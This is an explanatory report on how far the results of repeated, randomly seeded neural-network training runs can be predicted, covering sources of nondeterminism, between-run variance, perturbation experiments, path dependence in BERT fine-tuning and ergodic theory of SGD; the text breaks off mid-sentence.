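# How far the outcomes of repeated, random training runs can be predicted

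## What varies between training runs, and what there is to predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function good at some task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. The search uses random choices at several points, so training the same network twice on the same data normally produces two different models. The two often have almost the same test score but differ on individual answers. Occasionally one develops a skill or a fault that the other lacks.

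Developers want to know in advance which features of a model follow from the training procedure and which depend on chance. In this report, a recipe is everything in a training procedure (data, network architecture, settings) except the random choices. A training run is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained model. An aggregate outcome is a single number that summarises a model's behaviour, such as its accuracy on a test set or the share of conversations in which it misbehaves.

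### Where chance enters

Nearly all training uses some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The software starts from random weights. At each step it takes a small batch of training examples, runs the network on them and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves each weight slightly the other way:

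new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on this batch

The learning rate is a small positive number, and a run may repeat the step many thousands of times. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient on the whole training set, and a different batch would have changed the weights slightly differently. This is why the method is called "stochastic".

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of randomness in training. The software draws the starting weights at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. It also shuffles the data, which determines which examples share a batch and when they appear. Many image recipes use augmentation, which randomly alters the pictures, for example by flipping them left to right. Some recipes use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's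 internal units at each step. All of these rely on a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. A researcher can study one source at a time by changing its seed and holding the others fixed.

Not every training recipe has all of these sources of randomness. In the language-model runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), only the starting weights and the data order varied. Across five models per setting, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources contributed independent errors, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105, so their effects do not simply add up. Estimates from five models are rough, but these fit the finding from perturbation experiments that training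 magnifies very small differences, so either source alone produces most of the spread.

Arithmetic is another, less obvious source of variation. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: in single precision, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums among many parallel units, and in their fastest modes they add the partial results in whatever order the units finish. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Setting a random seed doesn't control this variation. A user can only turn it off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library they tested.

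Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of randomness, because the model trains on its own randomly sampled attempts at a task. Training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely, so a lucky attempt early on changes the weights that generate all the later ones. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolates this effect by restoring one run to its exact state at step 150, keeping the data order fixed and changing only the randomness of later attempts. The continuations still came to differ in how the model reported its own failures.

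### When a fixed seed does not fix the result

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an industry benchmark that times how long computer systems take to train standard networks to a set quality. One of those networks, MiniGo, learns to play Go on a small board by playing against itself. The number of passes through the data that it needed to reach that quality varied considerably from run to run, even among runs with the same seed.

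*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) trained a small image classifier five times with the same starting weights and data order. On CPUs, the five models were identical. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on 3.7% of test images. CPU runs with different starting weights and data orders disagreed on 8.0%. Accuracy was about 91.7% in every case.

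Engineers can remove this noise, but doing so can slow training. In the setup of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), fixing the seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation makes every repeat produce the same network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models, describes deterministic low-level routines for training with "minimal performance overhead", though Qiang and colleagues report that determinism reduces the speed of one part of the computation in widely used software by up to 37.9%. Determinism is also fragile. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, all five runs of an identical setup matched bit for bit, but training proceeded differently when the only change was how the software split each batch into smaller pieces, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic.

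Reproducing a run on different hardware is even harder. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. They trained a language model so that anyone can reproduce every step exactly on any of these chips, but this cost about five times as much as training with standard software.

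Determinism helps with prediction less than it seems to. A deterministic run is repeatable, but nobody knows its outcome until it has finished once, and replaying one seed exactly gives no evidence about another. *LODESTAR* (2026) reports that, for one reinforcement learning recipe, repeating a run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010, whereas the standard deviation across three data seeds was 0.0054. Perfectly deterministic hardware would therefore have left most of the spread across seeds in place.

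### The population of runs and four targets of prediction

In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) formally treat a recipe, together with its random choices, as defining a probability distribution over final weights. Runs with fresh seeds are independent draws from this distribution, which is the population of runs. Any aggregate outcome can be computed from the weights, so it also has a distribution, usually a much simpler one. Two models can have different boundaries between categories and exactly the same accuracy, so accuracy may be predictable even when the learned function is not.

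The population consists of the runs that a single recipe can produce. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects that varying only the seed gives a small and biased sample of the models an architecture could yield, since learning rates and other settings could vary as well. That is a fair objection when comparing architectures, but those are exactly the models of interest to someone who has settled on a recipe and wants to know what it will produce.

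A forecast about the population can aim at four different things:

- the mean of the aggregate outcome over many runs
- the spread between runs
- the probability that a run crosses some threshold, such as passing a test or misbehaving more than an agreed amount
- the result of the next single run

A forecast can be accurate for a recipe's mean score and still be far off for a single run. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compares two versions of a recipe that differ in how varied the model's self-generated practice data are. With three seeds each, they scored 21.2 ± 7.9 and 20.8 ± 2.1. A forecast of 21 would have been within 0.2 points of both means. But the first version's individual runs scored 30.3, 16.2 and 17.1, so the forecast would have missed one of them by nine points. One of those three runs passes a threshold of 25, while none of the second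 version's runs do.

### Variance within runs and between them

Two training recipes can have the same average rate of misbehaviour but very different variation between runs. In a simplified example, every model trained with recipe A misbehaves in 30% of its conversations. With recipe B, 30% of models misbehave in every conversation and the other 70% never do. A user who has one conversation with a randomly chosen model faces a 30% risk under either recipe.

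Let X be 1 if a conversation goes wrong and 0 if it does not, and let p be the misbehaviour rate of the particular model, which may vary from run to run. The law of total variance splits the variance of X in two:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | model)] + Var(E[X | model]) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here E is the average over the population of runs. The first term is the within-run variance, which measures how much one model's responses differ when a tester samples it repeatedly. The second is the between-run variance, which measures how much models differ from each other. Under A, p is always 0.3, so the within-run term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the between-run term is 0. Under B, p is either 0 or 1, so the within-run term is 0 and the between-run term is 0.21, which gives the same total as A.

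| Target | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean misbehaviour rate | 30% | 30% |
| Spread between runs (standard deviation) | 0 points | 46 points |
| Probability that a run misbehaves more than half the time | 0% | 30% |
| Next single run | 30% | 0% or 100% |

The split also determines how much a tester can learn. With m runs and n conversations per run, the variance of the overall average is

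Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(m × n)

For 10 runs of 1,000 conversations each, the standard error (the typical distance of the measured average from the true mean) is √(0.21/10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, under A and √(0.21/10), or about 14.5 points, under B. Recording more conversations per run doesn't reduce B's error, because one conversation is enough to tell which kind of model it is. The tester would need 10,000 runs to measure B's mean as precisely as A's. An analyst who pools all 10,000 conversations and applies the textbook formula for a percentage will usually report an error of about half a point for either recipe, which is about thirty times too small for B. A developer who trains a single model under B has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

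Real recipes mix the two kinds of variance, and separating them takes both repeated training and repeated testing. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) does both for robot arms. With one control system, SmolVLA, trained on 100 demonstrations, the model from one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The model from another seed succeeded in none, and in none again on a re-test, which looks like a difference between the models. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed produced a model that succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, but only twice when the team tested the same weights again six days later.

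Testing each model carefully does not replace repeating the training. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured the same behavioural effect in three reinforcement learning runs that used one recipe with different seeds, and found values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls.

Within-run variation can be large in a finished language model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to each of four models of modest size and sampled 20 responses per prompt, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Another language model classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one classification across the 20 responses. A single response matched the majority classification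 92.4% of the time.

Those flip rates pool four temperatures, so part of the variation comes from the changed setting rather than chance. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, 9.5% of prompts flipped in one of the models, which Larsen thinks may be due to GPU rounding noise. The overall refusal rate is much steadier than the individual verdicts. On average, 94% to 97% of the responses to a prompt fell in its majority class, so if the prompts vary independently, the chance error in a refusal rate over all 876 prompts is below one percentage point. But the seeds in the study only control sampling from finished models, so the results don't show whether any of the four models would refuse as often if it were trained again.

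Test scores also contain noise unrelated to training. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law of total variance, with test questions in place of trained models, to separate the variation in a model's answers from the variation due to the choice of questions. Sampling more answers averages away only the variation in answers. Neither source includes the variation between training runs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained one configuration with three seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the scores ranged over 7.7 points, though the usual error bar for their 1,000 questions was ±3.4.

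The fluctuation of a score during one run does not measure how much scores vary between runs, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns in a discussion of how many seeds a comparison needs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) still uses the fluctuation over the last stretch of training as its practical measure of noise, because repeatedly training large language models with new seeds is too expensive. This substitution would be sound if training were ergodic, meaning that averages along one long run equal averages over many independent runs.

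### The law of large numbers and its limits

If runs are independent draws from one population, their average outcome approaches the population mean as the number of runs grows (the law of large numbers). The typical error of the average is the between-run standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, plus a contribution from imperfect testing of each model. The individual runs don't have to be alike, so the law holds for recipe B as well as for A, although B's average converges far more slowly.

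To account for variation between training runs, the MLPerf benchmark requires 5 runs on vision tasks and 10 on the others. Mattson and colleagues chose these numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% or 10% of one another, respectively. The organisers drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. This is sensible for timing hardware, but a developer worried about rare failures should keep all the runs, since an outlier may be the one that matters.

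The law of large numbers guarantees that the average will settle as runs accumulate, but it doesn't give the value in advance. A forecast made before the first run has to come from theory or from other recipes, usually smaller versions of the same recipe that take less compute, and each of those has its own population of runs with its own mean.

It also offers little to a developer who can do only one large run. Computing resources limit the number of runs. Even OPEN-1B, a small model by current standards with 1.6 billion parameters, occupied 48 GPUs for 29.5 days. The typical error in predicting the next run from the average of m earlier runs is σ√(1 + 1/m), where σ is the between-run standard deviation. However many runs are averaged, this error never falls below σ, which is 46 points for recipe B. If the spread is tiny, one run is as good a guide as the mean. Such a developer therefore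 needs to know the spread first, but can't estimate it from a single run.

Finally, averaging removes only what differs between runs. If the data contain a mistake or the reward favours the wrong behaviour, every run is affected, and averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained language models to reason in Greek and found that the finished models obeyed an explicit request to think in English less than half the time. They attribute this to the training recipe, in which case more seeds would only have measured the fault more precisely. Similarly, when ten runs all start from one existing model, as most fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) does, their average approaches the mean for that starting model, including the effects of any accident in its original training.

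## Perturbation experiments: how far two nearly identical runs diverge

To find out how much small accidents matter in training, researchers cause one on purpose. They copy a network, change the copy very slightly, train both in exactly the same way and compare the finished models. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use this procedure:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step, which may be step zero.
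2. Copy it and add a small random change to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches in the same order, using deterministic computation.
4. Measure how far apart they are.

When the team left out the change in step 2, the two networks came out identical, so any difference at the end comes from that change. Ordinary repeated runs can't isolate the effect of a single change, because new noise enters at every step. Because this experiment has only one disturbance, it shows whether the effect grows or fades during training.

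### From a single bit to the line between two networks

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet (a common type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They compared runs with and without the smallest change a computer can represent to one weight in the first layer, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. But when training ended after 500 passes, one network scored 90.0% and the other 90.12%.

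They repeated this with 100 different one-bit changes. The accuracy of the finished models had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and pairs of models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. When they varied every source of randomness at once, the figures were only slightly higher, at 0.26 points and 10.7%. This fits the language-model runs described earlier, in which either source of randomness alone produced most of the spread.

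Some models lack this instability. In a linear classifier, which scores each category by a weighted sum of the pixel values, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions. Adding one layer of internal units brought the instability back. On MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, a one-bit change led to different predictions on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied.

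Another way to compare two trained networks is to test the networks that lie between them. If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of final weights, every point on the straight line between them is also a network:

α × W₁ + (1 − α) × W₂, with α between 0 and 1

For each pair of networks, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested 30 mixtures of the two networks' weights, which lie on the straight line between them. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two networks. Two networks are "linearly mode connected" if there is practically no barrier, with two percentage points allowed for noise. Researchers often picture loss as height in a landscape, where connected networks lie in the same valley, or basin, and a barrier is a ridge between two basins.

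Frankle and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, without perturbing its weights, and gave each copy its own data order and augmentation from then on. When they made the copies before the first step, the copies ended up in different basins for all but the smallest network, and error on the line between their weights rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made somewhat later ended up in the same basin. This change came after 1.5% and 3% of training for two networks on CIFAR-10, and after 16% and 20% for two larger networks on ImageNet, a much bigger photo collection. The CIFAR-10 results stayed the same when every copy got a full-length run, so the later copies did not end up in the same basin just because they had less time to drift apart.

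Two models in the same basin can still differ in accuracy. Summers and Dinneen also trained their networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and introduced randomness only after that. Accuracy varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start, although a similar network on the same images was stable in Frankle's sense after 3% of training. It seems that the basin is fixed early, but chance can still affect the exact accuracy until much later.

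### The size and timing of the change

Kwok and colleagues measured each change relative to the size of the network's initial weights, and measured barriers in training loss instead of error. In their standard setting, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% before the first training step reliably led to a large barrier between the finished networks. Even changing a single weight was enough, though this is well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.

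The same changes had much less effect when the team made them 0.5% of the way through training, a little over a hundred steps in. Halfway through, only a very large change, 10% of the initial size, left any barrier. Training thus begins with a short chaotic phase, after which changes to the network have steadily less effect.

The direction of the change mattered only later in training. The team compared random noise with a change of the same size in the direction of one extra training step on a random batch. At the start of training both led to high barriers, but networks further into training withstood the noise better than the change from the extra step.

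Reordering a network's internal units doesn't change what it computes, so a barrier could appear between two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Kwok and colleagues used a standard algorithm to line the units up, and the barriers remained as high as before. A better algorithm might still lower them, but pairs with higher barriers also differed more in how their last layers represented the images, by a measure that ignores the order of the units.

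Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers that resulted from changes at step zero. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, made training less stable. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights).

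Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so one might expect it to be past the chaotic phase, and for ResNets it largely was. ResNets pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had barriers of practically zero after changes of up to 1%.

The results for language models were less consistent. The team fine-tuned three versions of MultiBERT, a re-creation of Google's language model BERT, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. Even so, it performed well on one of those two tasks, reaching 91% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the version with the least pre-training. More pre-training also reduced stability in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, when the team fine-tuned it on mathematics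 problems.

### Lyapunov exponents

The term "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they grow. If two runs start a small distance δ apart, then after t steps their distance is about

δ × e^(λt)

until they are as far apart as the system allows. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic, and if it is negative, the runs converge. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the consequence for forecasting: a difference δ reaches size one after about log(1/δ)/λ steps. Better measurements extend this horizon only slowly, which is why weather forecasts have a limited range.

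Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured the exponent for a small network that classifies the MNIST digits. They drew 50 sets of starting weights and made five copies of each, shifting every weight by at most 10⁻⁸. They then trained all the networks and measured each copy's distance from its original by adding up the differences between their weights. At a learning rate of 10, this distance grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data, with an average exponent of 0.68 per pass, so it roughly doubled with every pass (e^0.68 is about 2). By Farid's formula, a difference of 10⁻⁸ grows to 1 after ln(10⁸)/0.68, or about 27 passes. Making the starting difference a thousand times smaller would add only about ten passes.

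At low learning rates, the difference between nearly identical runs did not grow exponentially. Exponential growth began at a learning rate between 1 and 10. Training was fastest near 7.5, where almost every starting point led to chaotic training. At 20, the network failed to learn.

This may not carry over to ordinary training. The small network saw the whole training set at every step and had a constant learning rate, so there was no batch noise. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in their ResNets, either in the distance between weights or in the barriers. Their curves for small and large changes were also nearly the same, whereas under steady exponential growth a change a hundred times larger would keep the distance a hundred times larger until it levelled off. The two results could be compatible if runs diverge very quickly at first and then more slowly, but neither experiment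 establishes that they do.

In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), the same physicists studied where chaotic runs end up. They compressed each state of the network into a single number while preserving the distances between states as well as possible. For each learning rate, they trained one network and 25 slightly altered copies. The end states lay close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and scattered widely above that. At a learning rate of 10, they trained 250 copies from each of ten starting points and measured the gaps between neighbouring end states. The average gap depended on the starting point, but once they divided the gaps by that average, the ten distributions were statistically indistinguishable. They could not in practice predict where any one copy would end, but the relative spacing of the end states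 was much the same for all ten starting points.

### Why diverging runs can have the same accuracy

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how the models behave. In the ResNets that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a change of 0.001% at the start led to a final distance of 39.4, and a change a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The barrier was zero in both cases, so the networks stayed in one basin.

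Individual predictions also diverge. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the outputs of two models whose training runs differed by one bit, accuracy rose by 1.82 points, which could not happen if both made the same mistakes.

Two models that disagree on many individual images can still have nearly the same accuracy over the whole test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so two models that disagree on 10.6% of them disagree on about 1,060. If an independent coin flip decided which model was right on each of those images, their scores would typically differ by √1,060, or about 33 images, which is 0.33 percentage points. (The true figure is slightly lower, since on some images both models are wrong in different ways.) The measured standard deviation of 0.21 points per model implies a typical difference of 0.21 × √2, or 0.30 points, so the disagreements cancel about as well as independent coin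 flips would. Similarly, all the CIFAR-10 recipes in *The Butterfly Effect* reached an average accuracy of 88% to 90% after perturbation, and the height of the barriers was unrelated to final accuracy.

An aggregate outcome such as final loss can also be sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes a small image classifier whose final loss, plotted against its starting weights, forms a fractal, a pattern with ever finer detail at smaller scales.

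*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* also reports that the overall size of the final weights changes smoothly with the learning rate when the rate is small and erratically when it is large. These results show that very similar runs can end with different losses, but not that the losses differ by much. A loss that varies erratically within a narrow range is still easy to forecast.

The bigger worry is that the coin flips may not be independent. If a chance event early in training decides whether a model picks up some general habit, thousands of predictions change together and the changes don't cancel out. Under recipe B from the earlier example, a single flipped bit could decide whether a model always misbehaves or never does. Measurements of weights and barriers alone would not reveal this, so researchers also have to test the finished models for the habit itself.

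### The argument over path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, discuss this problem as path dependence, meaning the degree to which a finished model's properties depend on accidents of its training and not on the recipe alone. They are mainly concerned with how a model behaves in situations unlike its training, such as whether it stays honest when nobody can check its answers. Many models may fit the training data equally well yet behave differently in those situations.

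At one extreme, small early events shape the final model. A feature that the network happens to learn first may make another unnecessary, so the other never develops. What the network learns early tends to stay, so a developer can check or correct a model midway through training and expect the result to last. But a good result from one run is weak evidence that the next will be good, and two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe may get models with different goals.

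At the other extreme, the training recipe determines the outcome. The network may learn features in a different order each time, but it reaches the same result, and a late reorganisation can erase what it learned earlier. One finished run is then a good guide to the others. A check midway through training is much less useful, because the property it finds may disappear, and early corrections may not last either.

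This picture assumes that properties which differ between runs are also the ones that settle early. That need not be so:

| | Settles early in training | Settles late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every run | A midway check and another run are both good guides | Another run is a good guide, a midway check is not |
| Differs between runs | A midway check is a good guide, another run is not | Neither is a good guide |

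In the image classifiers, different outcomes of one training process can fall in different cells. Both the basin and the last few tenths of a point of accuracy differ between runs, but the basin settles early and those last tenths settle late.

A common reply to this debate is therefore that the answer depends on the training process and the property in question. This seems right. A single pair of runs that behave differently is enough to demonstrate path dependence, but ruling it out would take evidence that the models agree on practically every input.

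### A test case: BERT and RoBERTa

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) provide such a test for a language task in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They examined 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in their seeds, which fixed the data order and the starting weights of the output layer. A model can do well on this task by a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the sentences share most of their words. To detect the shortcut, the team used pairs such as "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse", which contain the same words although neither sentence implies the other.

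The barriers between the models divided them into two clusters, the smaller with only 12 members. On ordinary test pairs, the large cluster averaged 84.4% and the small one 83.9%. On the trick pairs, the large cluster averaged 30.1% and the small one 9.6%. Models in the small cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words, while those in the large one were more sensitive to grammar.

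In this case, an early accident did produce a general habit, and an aggregate outcome diverged with it. But scores on the trick pairs also varied within clusters, with a standard deviation of 11 points in the large cluster alone. By the law of total variance, cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in these scores across all 100 models.

The chance that a new run will land in the small cluster can still be estimated. Twelve of the 100 models did, so the estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The ordinary test scores alone would have given little reason to suspect that there were two kinds of model.

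Checking a model partway through fine-tuning would often have predicted which cluster it ended up in. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on a second task, spotting duplicate questions. Models near the centre of a cluster moved further in, while some near the edge of the small cluster drifted towards the large one. A model's cluster mattered less in this task, since the two clusters differed by only 1.2 points on its trick questions. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest, and it generalised better than they did.

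RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for much longer. When Juneja and colleagues analysed fine-tuned RoBERTa models in the same way, they found no clear clusters, and the models did better on the trick pairs. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues from this result that after long pre-training one set of features stands out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. As further support, it cites work that successfully averaged the weights of several fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which is unlikely to work unless the models share a basin. Training of large language models usually stops well before they have learned all they can from their data, so the post predicts that their fine-tuning will be path-dependent.

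The evidence for this lesson is weak. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so the length of pre-training may not be the cause. Although the RoBERTa models did not form clusters, the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models. In the MultiBERT and OLMo experiments, longer pre-training sometimes raised the barriers, which is evidence against the lesson. But those experiments did not test whether the models generalised differently, so they don't refute the claim about behaviour.

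Changing the fine-tuning recipe had a clearer effect. Juneja and colleagues also looked at BERT models in which the new output layer was trained first, with all other weights frozen, before the whole network was trained. Training only the output layer is a problem with a single basin, so every run should start the main phase from nearly the same place. The barriers shrank, and the separate clusters disappeared apart from a slight outlier.

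## Ergodic theory: when one long run stands for many

It took 100 fine-tuning runs to show that BERT models fall into two clusters. A developer who can't train that many times might hope to learn as much from one long run by measuring the model at many points and treating the measurements as if they came from separate runs. Ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the physics of gases, gives the conditions under which this works.

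### Training as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state and new chance events. SGD with a constant learning rate is a Markov chain in which the state is the set of weights and the chance event is the draw of the next batch. Some training methods need a larger state. Momentum, for example, carries part of each weight change into the next, so the state must also include the latest change. If the software reshuffles the data before every pass, the batches within a pass depend on one another, but the weights at the end of successive passes still form a Markov chain. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks is also a Markov chain, because the current weights determine the probability of each possible attempt.

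Individual runs are random, but the population of runs changes in a completely regular way. Let μₖ be the distribution of the weights over all possible runs after k steps. Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024), in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write its evolution as

μₖ₊₁ = Pμₖ

where P is a fixed operation that adds up, for each region of weight space, the chances of stepping into it from every possible position. There is no randomness in this equation. Two developers who use the same recipe get different models but have the same μₖ. In principle they could compute it and read off the mean, the spread and any threshold probability without training anything. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights, so mathematicians study what μₖ approaches when k is large.

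An invariant distribution μ satisfies Pμ = μ. Each run keeps moving, but the population as a whole stays the same after every further step. The distribution is ergodic if it does not break up into separate parts that runs never cross between. In that case, for a quantity h such as test accuracy,

[h(w₀) + h(w₁) + … + h(w_T₋₁)] / T → average of h over μ

as T grows, for practically every starting point drawn from μ. The left side comes from one run and the right side from infinitely many. If there is only one invariant distribution, and the chain does not go round in a fixed cycle, the population also settles into μ wherever the runs began.

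*Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem* (2025) lists conditions under which one long run can stand for many: the weights stay in a bounded region, the learning rate is fixed, and the noise is independent from step to step and can take any small value around zero. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves, under its own assumptions about the loss and the noise, that SGD has an invariant distribution even when the loss has several valleys. It also proves a central limit theorem for averages along a run, so their errors follow a bell curve and shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

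### One basin

The simplest example has a single weight w and the loss ½aw², a valley with its lowest point at zero. The constant a sets how steep the sides are, and the true gradient is aw. Suppose each batch gives the gradient as aw − ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean 0 and variance σ², independent from step to step. One step with learning rate η is then

w′ = w − η(aw − ξ) = (1 − ηa)w + ηξ

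The errors average to zero across runs, so each step multiplies the mean of w by 1 − ηa. With a = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9. If every run starts at w = 10, the mean after 100 steps is 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0003, so the starting point has almost no effect by then.

The variance V of w across runs changes at each step to

V′ = (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ²

In the invariant distribution V′ equals V, which gives

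V × [1 − (1 − ηa)²] = η²σ², and so V = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa))

This holds for learning rates between 0 and 2/a. Above 2/a, each step overshoots the valley by more than the last, and w grows without limit. With a = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, V is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, and the standard deviation is about 0.23.

Measurements along one run are less informative than the same number of separate runs, because nearby values of w are correlated. The correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring steps and 0.9ᵏ between steps k apart. Adding up these correlations gives an autocorrelation time of 19 steps, which means that 19 steps of one run give as much information about the mean as one independent run. Once the run has settled, a further 10,000 steps therefore estimate the mean as precisely as 526 separate runs would, with a standard error of about 0.01. One long run is enough to estimate the mean and spread of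 the population, but the value of w at its last step is still uncertain by 0.23.

The time average may also differ from the best value of the weight. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) shows that the average approaches the optimum for quadratic losses like this one. For other losses with a single valley, it generally settles a small distance from the optimum, roughly proportional to the learning rate.

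### Two basins

Now suppose that a network's loss has two basins. Models in one basin succeed at some task 90% of the time, and models in the other 20% of the time. Chance events early in training send 60% of runs into the better basin and 40% into the worse one, and no run ever leaves. The population mean is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

and the standard deviation between runs is 34 points. No single run shows a success rate anywhere near 62%. A developer who follows one run will measure 90% or 20%, and following it for longer only makes the wrong figure more precise.

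Each basin here has its own invariant distribution. Any blend of the two is also invariant, so the existence of an invariant distribution proves little about whether one long run can stand for many. The proportions of the blend depend on how the runs start. If a different choice of starting weights sent 70% of runs into the better basin, the mean would rise to 69%. In Markov chain terms, this is path dependence. Only repeated runs can reveal the proportions.

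Shirokoff and Zaleski prove that SGD can behave like this when the loss is a sum of separate functions, one for each weight. Every run ends up in one of several regions that it cannot leave, and each region has exactly one invariant distribution. The population of runs converges to a mixture of these distributions, where each one's share is the probability that a run ends up in its region.

In one example, a single weight x has the loss ¼(1 − x²)², with minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier between them. Each step moves down the gradient and adds a random kick of size ηλ to the left or right, where η is the learning rate. The barrier's steepest slope is 2/(3√3), about 0.385. If λ is larger than that, enough kicks in the same direction will carry a run across. If λ is smaller, the pull back into the basin at the steepest point is stronger than any kick, so no run ever crosses. Raising the learning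 rate doesn't help a run cross, at least within the range the proof covers, because it increases the pull and the kick by the same factor.

A common approximation replaces the noise of SGD with continuous Gaussian noise, whose kicks have no maximum size. It wrongly predicts that every run will eventually cross to the other side. The example also shows that the conditions listed in *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem* are too weak. Kicks spread evenly between −ηλ and ηλ can take any small value around zero, yet every run stays on its own side when λ is below 0.385.

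Another example has three basins, with the lowest loss in the middle one. For a range of noise levels, runs that start in the middle basin eventually leave it for good and settle in one of the others. The invariant distributions then contain no models from the middle basin.

These examples prove that ergodicity can fail, but not that it usually does, because no real neural network has a loss that separates weight by weight.

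### More weights than data

Ergodicity can also fail without any barriers. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) analyses SGD on linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Let α be the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. When α is below 1, the examples constrain every direction in weight space, and the starting point stops mattering. When α is above 1, a fraction (α − 1)/α of the directions has no effect on the training loss. The gradient has no component along these directions, so the weights keep their starting values in them however long the run.

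This shows up in the test error. For α above 1, its long-run value is

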